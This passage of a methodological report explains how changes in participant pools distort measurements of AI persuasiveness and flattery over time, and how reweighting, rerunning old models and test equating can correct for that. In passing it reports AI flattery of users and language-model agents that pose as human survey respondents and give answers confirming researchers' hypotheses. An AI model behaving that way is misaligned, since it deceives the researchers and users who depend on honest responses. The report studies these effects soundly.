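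Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first used *trap questions* about things that almost certainly hadn't happened, such as a visit to the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents claimed to have made. The second used a commercial prescreening service, which asked its own questions and checked technical data before the survey. The third was to collect people's names and addresses and keep only those who could be matched to a list of registered voters.

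| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 pp | 3 pp | 4 pp | 9 pp |
| Lead for Kamala Harris in reported votes | 0 | 3 pp | 6 pp | 7 pp |

The questions in the second row covered many uncommon experiences, so almost nobody should truthfully say yes to ten of them. The third row shows how much more often people chose an answer when it appeared near the top of the list, though its position should not matter to someone who reads the whole list. By both measures, trap questions and prescreening improved the data, although prescreening removed nearly half the sample.

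Matching respondents to voter records made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. About half the sample refused to give a name and address, and only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who was not necessarily them.

Screening also changed the sample's politics. Donald Trump had just won the election by about 2 points, but the unscreened sample was evenly split. Bogus respondents tended to claim that they had voted for Trump, perhaps because they named the winner, so removing them left more Harris voters than Trump voters. A developer that introduces screening may therefore get more careful participants whose starting opinions differ from those of its earlier participants.

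In the Lucid survey, about 12% of answers to an open-ended question were problematic, but only 1% of all answers looked AI-written. Mercer notes that those were easy to spot and that others may have gone undetected. The survey is almost two years old, so it can't show how common AI answers are on Lucid now.

### How contamination changes a persuasion score

A persuasion score is a weighted average of the effects on each group of participants, so it changes with the share of automated respondents and how much their answers shift.

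The table uses invented numbers. An old model moves people by 10 percentage points, and a new one that is 25% stronger moves them by 12.5.

| Automated respondents | Their movement | Old model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 pp | 12.5 pp |
| 1% | 0 pp | 9.9 pp | 12.4 pp |
| 20% | 0 pp | 8.0 pp | 10.0 pp |
| 1% | 30 pp | 10.2 pp | 12.7 pp |
| 20% | 30 pp | 14.0 pp | 16.0 pp |

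Suppose the developer tested the old model on people alone and the new one after automated respondents who never change their answers had become 20% of the pool. Both models would score 10.0 pp, which would hide the new model's real improvement (masking). If the same 20% instead moved by 30 pp, an unchanged old model would rise from 10.0 to 14.0 pp, which would look like an improvement (mimicking).

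Automated respondents distort a comparison between models less if their share of the pool and their behaviour both stay constant. If they make up 20% of the pool and their answers never shift in either test, the scores are 8.0 and 10.0 percentage points. The new model still scores 25% higher, but the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0 points.

Better screening can also raise a model's score when the model hasn't changed. If a new check removes half of the automated respondents from the 20% case and no people, automated respondents fall to 11% of the remaining sample. If the old model doesn't change their answers, its score rises from 8.0 to 8.9 pp, which is closer to the truth.

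In simulations, chatbot assistance has both reduced and inflated measured effects. Sehgal and colleagues cite one in which 10% assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, exactly what the weighted average gives if assisted respondents don't react at all. In another, 4.4% assistance inflated an effect by 2.3 pp. For a weighted average to produce that result, the effect among assisted respondents would have to be about 52 pp larger than among everyone else. At a 1% assistance rate, the same gap would add only about 0.5 pp.

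People who use AI for only part of their response are hard to classify in this calculation. Someone who reads an argument, changes their mind and asks ChatGPT only to write a comment about it has still been persuaded, and their final rating is valid. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to rate the argument is closer to an automated respondent. Bogus respondents usually pull the score towards zero, as inattentive people do.

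Chatbot-written responses could distort the average ratings in a study of flattery. Suppose people rate an AI's answers 5.0 out of 7 on average and chatbots rate them 6.0. If chatbots supply 20% of the ratings, the average rises to 5.2. Open-ended comments may also become kinder. Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the survey that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, says suspicious answers first stood out partly because they were too nice and lacked the usual snark.

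### How persuadable automated respondents are

There is little direct evidence on how persuadable language models are compared with people, so it is hard to choose a realistic figure for how much automated respondents' answers would change. Westwood's agent could produce answers that confirmed a hypothesis, so an agent that identified a study as one on persuasion might report a large change of opinion, while one answering as a person with firm political views might report none.

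Instructions seem to matter a great deal. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests, GPT-5.4-mini was correct far more often after repeated disagreement when told to be objective than when told to be strongly sycophantic. Models also differ. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend, while GPT-5 never did. These results make it unlikely that one figure would suit every automated respondent, although giving up a position under pressure isn't the same as changing an attitude on a survey.

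Automated participants could therefore cause drift even if their share of the pool stayed constant. If that share were 20% and operators replaced programs that never change their answers with language models whose answers move by 30 pp, the old model's score would rise from 8.0 to 14.0 pp.

On Prolific, this uncertainty probably matters little at present. With 1% automated respondents, the old model would score 9.9 pp if their answers didn't move and 10.4 pp if they moved by 50 pp. With 16%, the highest rate that Gordon and colleagues found on MTurk, the score would range from 8.4 to 16.4 pp under the same assumptions. A developer using a platform like MTurk could narrow that range by giving its persuasion test to several common language models under different instructions and measuring how far their answers move.

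## Separating changes in people from changes in models

Researchers have measured some of the nine kinds of drift much better than others. The last column of the table shows how each kind would affect a developer's comparison of a new model's score with an old model's published score.

| Case | Source of drift | Observed over time? | Size | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Stricter voters | Yes, on unchanged models | "Both are bad" votes up 1–2 pp a month | Masks progress, or mimics a decline in an unchanged model |
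| Mechanical Turk and Prolific | New members, attention and practice | Yes | Effects about a quarter smaller in the 2020 pandemic and in repeated experiments | Masks, unless beginners flood in |
| Google DeepMind's three countries | Mix of nationalities | No, inferred from differences between countries | Policy donations of about 9% in the UK and 20% in India | Either |
| UK AI Security Institute | Returning participants | Partly, with one unchanged model in two rounds | Effect 5–15% smaller, but on different topics | Masks |
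| Recognition of AI text | Practice or suspicion | No, inferred from differences between readers | 52–95% correct, depending on the readers and texts | Unclear |
| Suspicion of AI | Belief that an AI wrote the message | No, inferred from random labels | At most about 1 pp out of 9.7, not significant | Masks slightly, if at all |
| GPT-4o's 2025 update | New questions and instructions | No published before-and-after scores | Unknown | Either |
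| Awareness of flattery | Knowledge that chatbots flatter | No, inferred from random warnings | Quality ratings down 0.14 standard deviations | Mimics a decline in quality |
| Chatbot-written answers | Participants' use of AI | Yes, with no detectable trend | About 1% of Prolific submissions | Either, but small |

Randomly assigning labels and warnings shows how scores would change if the participant pool became more suspicious or aware, but not whether that has happened. No published study seems to have repeated a persuasion experiment several years later with the same AI-written messages.

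For persuasion, changes in participants' attention and practice are the most concerning, because a drop of a quarter in the measured effect is enough to hide a 25% increase in a model's persuasiveness. Most of the likely changes in participants would also make a new model look less persuasive than it is, so a developer who ignores them is more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

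### Controlling who takes part

Comparing results with a control group removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers everyone's answers equally, but not the effect of a change in how easily participants are persuaded. Developers can correct for part of that change by adjusting the mix of participants. A *quota* sets how many people of each kind a study admits, while *reweighting* gives some participants' answers more weight after an open study has finished.

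In the invented two-group example, occasional users fell from 70% of the pool to 30%. The developer can restore the original mix by counting each occasional user 2.33 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) and each daily user 0.43 times (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The new model's score then rises from 9.75 to 12.75 pp. This is 25% above the old model's published 10.2, so the developer recovers the true gain without running the old model again.

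Unequal weights make the result less precise. Here, 1,000 weighted participants give about as much precision as 568 unweighted ones. A quota avoids this loss, but it takes longer to fill, and the last people recruited for a scarce group may not be typical of it.

Both methods correct only for traits that the researcher has recorded, so a quota for men and women wouldn't have kept out the beginners who joined Prolific after the TikTok video. Neither method can correct for changes within individual people.

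The meaning of a trait can also change. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026), a paper on comparing exam results, discusses using background information such as school grades to adjust for differences between groups of students. It warns that this method is at risk if the information means something different in each group or relates differently to the scores. "Daily AI user" could easily have this problem. In 2023 the label might have described an enthusiast, but in 2026 it might describe an office worker whose email program includes a chatbot. In that case, reducing daily users to 30% of the sample wouldn't recreate the 2023 pool.

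Excluding people who have taken part before removes the effect of practice gained in the developer's own studies, but it discards a lot of data. In the first three experiments of the 2026 project by Hackenburg and colleagues, keeping only first conversations would have left a quarter of the data and made the margins of error roughly twice as wide. It also wouldn't have excluded people who had used persuasive chatbots in another laboratory's study. If a developer runs many tests, the people still eligible will increasingly be those who joined recently, which also changes the composition of the sample.

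The alternative is to keep returning participants and estimate how the AI's effect changes with each conversation. For example, a fall from 16 to 12 percentage points over three conversations is about 1.3 points per conversation. The developer can then report the estimated effect on beginners in every round, even if the mix of experience changes. This uses all the data, but the estimate of the change per conversation should come from following the same people.

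### Keeping the question and the answer the same

Keeping the wording of instructions fixed prevents drift caused by rewriting them, but people may still apply the same words differently, as they did when blue dots became rare. If the wording has to change, the developer can use both versions for one round, randomly assigning raters to the old or new instruction and having everyone judge the same saved answers. This gives the old model a score under the new instruction.

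Saved answers are useful even when the instructions stay the same. Chen and colleagues point out that a frozen model on Chatbot Arena still receives new prompts, so a fixed set of questions and answers would be a stricter reference. They also suggest asking for both a relative and an absolute judgment on every comparison.

Suppose raters accept 80% of a saved set of answers one year and 70% the next. The prompts and answers are the same, so harder prompts or a change in the model can't explain the fall. The raters may have become stricter, or the saved answers may look worse because raters now see them alongside better ones. To test the second explanation, the developer could show some raters only the saved set.

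A persuasion study can show new participants the same written message, but it can't repeat a conversation exactly, because an AI's replies depend on what the participant types. The flashcards used by Akbulut and colleagues could serve as a fixed reference if later studies kept them word for word. If a later study with comparable participants found that the cards changed fewer minds, a likely explanation would be that people had become harder to persuade. Another possibility is that some had already heard the arguments.

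### Running the old model again

Testing the old and new models at the same time on people from the later pool controls for more kinds of drift than any of these other methods. Random assignment means that both models are tested on people with the same mix of habits, experience and attitudes, including any that nobody recorded.

The table continues the two-group example. In the second row, everyone becomes a fifth harder to persuade but the mix of users stays the same.

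| Change in the pool | Old model, published | Old model, rerun | New model | Gain over the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users rise from 30% to 70% | 10.2 pp | 7.8 pp | 9.75 pp | 25% |
| Everyone is a fifth harder to persuade | 10.2 pp | 8.16 pp | 10.2 pp | 25% |
| Daily users rise to 70% and recognise the old model's style | 10.2 pp | 6.4 pp | 9.75 pp | 52% |

In the first two rows, comparing the new model with the published score would suggest no improvement or a slight decline. Rerunning the old model shows the 25% gain in both rows.

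The method fails in the third row. Daily users have spent years reading text in the old model's style, and it now moves them by 4 pp instead of 6. They don't yet recognise the new model's style, so it still moves them by 7.5 pp. The old model scores 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4, or 6.4 pp, which makes the new model appear 52% stronger. The formula for splitting a change in score doesn't correct this, because it measures the model part against the old model's reduced score and gives 3.35 pp instead of 1.95.

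The 52% correctly describes how the two models affect people today. It is wrong only as an estimate of how much more persuasive the new model is than the old model was when people were equally unfamiliar with the old model's style. Part of the new model's lead may also disappear once people get used to its style.

A reference model corrects the ratio between two models' effects only if drift changes both effects by the same proportion. To correct the difference between them, drift must instead change both effects by the same number of percentage points. If everyone becomes a fifth harder to persuade, for example, the ratio stays at 1.25 but the difference shrinks from 2.55 to 2.04 percentage points. The developer should decide in advance which of the two to report, or it may be tempted to choose the more convenient one.

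In most of the groups of Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues compared, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes was about a tenth of the average rejection rate, but for Korean prompts it was nearly a quarter. Their correction subtracts the same number of points from every model. If drift is generally proportional to the rejection rate, this will overcorrect models that voters seldom reject.

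Developers can check for the failure in the third row by rerunning two or three old models with different styles. If every model's effect has fallen by a fifth, a general change in the participants is a plausible cause. If one model's effect has fallen much more than the others', something specific to that model has changed, and it is a poor reference.

Human persuaders could serve as another reference, since participants' growing familiarity with AI text shouldn't much affect how they respond to a human unless they mistake the human for an AI. Human persuaders' skill may also be steadier than one would expect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours of coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (95% interval −0.5 to +2.5). But professional canvassers cost £140 an hour, and ordinary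 Prolific members, who cost £12, come from the same drifting pool as the participants.

### Test equating

Examination boards have a similar problem. They write new questions for each sitting so that nobody can memorize the answers, but the new version may be easier or harder than the last. *Test equating* adjusts the scores for that difference. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 in a year. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the students improved or the questions got easier.

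In a study of AI persuasion, the old and new models are like the two versions of the test, and the earlier and later participants are like the two groups of students. Examiners can randomly assign students to the old or new version, which is equivalent to a concurrent comparison. If they can give only one version at each sitting, they include some of the same questions in both versions.

Kolen illustrates the use of shared questions with two invented groups who take different versions of a 100-question test. Twenty of the questions appear in both versions.

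| | Group A, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the whole test | 72 | 77 |
| Average on the 20 shared questions | 13 (65%) | 15 (75%) |

Group B scored 10 percentage points higher on the shared questions but only 5 points higher on the whole test. This suggests that version 2 was about 5 points harder and that group B scored higher because its members knew more.

Kolen warns that this reasoning is too simple. Examiners must estimate how each group would have done on the version it didn't take, and different statistical methods give different answers. In his example, if a method put group B only 4 points ahead, group B would have scored 76 on version 1. Its 77 on version 2 would then make that version seem 1 point easier. Likewise, a developer with a shared reference could find a new model weaker or stronger than the old one, depending on how much change the developer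 expects in the models for a given change in the reference.

The shared questions should have the same mix of types as the whole test. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall but have opposite strengths, each scoring 80% on one type of question and 70% on the other. If three-quarters of the shared questions are the type that suits group B, group B appears to be 5 points better. A saved set of AI answers full of lavish praise could mislead in the same way if the test is mostly about subtler flattery, because raters may have become stricter about one kind of flattery and not the other.

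The shared questions must also keep their meaning. A medical question can become harder, or have a different correct answer, when medical knowledge changes, and a question's position in the test can affect its difficulty. The old model in the third row of the earlier table has the same problem as a reference, because readers now respond differently to the same answers. One of Kolen's remedies is to link a new test to two earlier ones through separate sets of shared questions and check that the results agree, which is a good reason to use more than one reference model.

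*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists several requirements for equating that testing programmes can rarely meet in full. For example, both versions of a test should have the same instructions, layout and timing, and the score adjustment shouldn't depend on which group of people the examiners use to calculate it.

The two-group example meets the second requirement because the new model is 25% stronger with everyone. If it were 25% stronger with occasional users and 50% stronger with daily users, a concurrent comparison would give a gain of 29% in the original pool and 38% in the later one. Each figure would be correct for its own pool, so a developer should report the gain for each group as well as the average.

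Moses notes that the SAT, an American college admissions test, used shared questions until its redesign in 2016 and has since used randomly equivalent groups. Random assignment needs weaker assumptions, so AI developers should prefer it whenever they can still run the old model. Sophisticated statistics are a poor substitute for random assignment. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 equating techniques on data from 1,000 real examinations, and reports still no consensus on which work best in which conditions.

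### Equating in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to use equating, but mostly with AI models in place of students. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides large benchmarks into parts, has the same models answer every part, and uses their results to place all the questions on one difficulty scale. This works because a frozen model can answer thousands of questions without learning from them. People who rate answers in two different years connect the two sets of ratings less reliably, because they may have changed in between.

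*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a reference set by testing questions on a panel of models. It keeps a question only if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, because questions that every model nearly always passes or fails are little help in comparing the models' ability. When a new model is too strong or too weak for the set, the method generates suitable questions and places them on the same scale. The same principle would help a developer choose saved answers for human raters. Answers that divide raters are more useful, because if everyone accepts an answer, a moderately stricter standard may not change its ratings.

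Shared questions often fail to keep the same difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined 250 mathematics problems that exist in many languages, using the 63 whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as the reference. Of the other 187, between 34% and 63% differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, depending on the language. Translation is a bigger change than the passing of a year, but the result suggests that a question's difficulty can change even when its content looks the same.

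Researchers can use simulated data to test how well they choose their references. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulated results for 315 prompts in ten languages, setting in advance which prompts would change in difficulty. It then counted how many of those prompts its method wrongly included among its 40 references. A developer could do the same with simulated raters before relying on a saved set of answers.

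None of these four papers uses equating to correct for drift in people. Chen and colleagues' correction for Chatbot Arena comes closest, using pairs of frozen models in place of shared questions.

### Retired models and the cost of a rerun

Old models disappear quickly. Of the 12 frozen models that Chen and colleagues list as being on Chatbot Arena in May 2023, 11 had gone by the end of August 2023, and the last, gpt-4-0314, received its final votes in June 2024. Outside researchers may be unable to rerun a company's old model because the company no longer offers it, as happened to Jones and colleagues with GPT-4.5.

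Models with published weights avoid this problem because anyone can store them. A company can also keep its own models, so it has less excuse for comparing a new model's results with an old figure. It needs to save the hidden instructions, length limits and other settings along with the weights.

When a reference has to be replaced, the developer should test it alongside its successor at least once. If the old reference scores 8 pp and the new one 10 pp with the same participants, the developer can convert later results from one to the other. Kolen cautions that errors build up along a chain of such conversions. If each conversion has an independent error of about 5%, the combined error after four is about 10%, plus any systematic error.

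The cost of participants isn't a strong objection. The published interval from Gallegos and colleagues' experiment implies that individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, about 1,000 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1.95 pp difference between the old and new models in the example. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £2,800. Even if surveys and platform fees doubled or tripled that, an AI company could easily afford it.

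The supply of participants is a more serious limit. Every rerun gives another thousand people practice with a persuasive chatbot, which makes inexperienced participants harder to find for the next one. A developer can reduce the number of people needed by testing several new models at once and using the same group of people who talked to the old model as the comparison for all of them.

### A fixed-standard figure and a current one

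Even if a developer could correct for all drift, it should keep the uncorrected result, because the harm a persuasive model can do depends on the people exposed to it. If the public really has become harder to persuade, the model is less dangerous now than it would have been three years ago. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a fixed-standard measure of quality and a current one.

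In the two-group example, the two figures would be:

- **Current figure:** 9.75 pp, the new model's effect on the people who take part now.
- **Fixed-standard figure:** 12.75 pp, an estimate of its effect on the original pool. This is the old model's published score multiplied by the gain in the concurrent comparison (10.2 × 9.75 ÷ 7.8).

The fixed-standard figure shows whether models are becoming more persuasive, while the current figure better reflects the risk of releasing a model today. The two figures can lead to different decisions. If the developer had set an alert threshold of 12 percentage points, the new model would exceed it on the fixed-standard figure but not on the current one.

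The higher figure is still worth taking seriously, partly because people on a crowdwork platform may have had much more exposure to persuasive chatbots than the general public. If daily users make up 70% of the participants but only 30% of the public, the model's average effect on the public today is 12.75 pp, not 9.75 pp. Researchers should therefore weight the current figure to match the present population, as far as they know its makeup. Resistance could also be temporary, especially if people have only learned to recognise a style that the next model won't have. A cautious developer would investigate when either figure crosses the threshold.

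The fixed-standard figure is only as reliable as its reference model. If daily users had come to recognise the old model's style, the same calculation would give 10.2 × 9.75 ÷ 6.4, or about 15.5 pp, well above the true 12.75 pp. Reporting the result for several reference models would show how much the figure depends on which one is used.

For flattery, a developer needs both the current score and a score corrected for changes in raters for each thing it measures. Suppose raters give a saved set of answers 5.5 out of 7 one year and 5.2 the next, while the developer's latest model scores 5.5 in the first year and its successor scores 5.4 in the second. Going by the current scores, users are slightly less satisfied. Adding back the 0.3 points that the saved answers lost raises the successor's score to 5.7, so its answers have probably improved. If the developer also measures how far flattering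 answers convince people they were right in a quarrel, it should correct that result with a separate reference, because awareness of flattery seems to lower ratings more than it lowers influence.

Other researchers can check either figure only if the developer publishes the test dates, the exact wording, each model's version and settings, the uncorrected score of every model and reference, and the share of participants who had taken part before.
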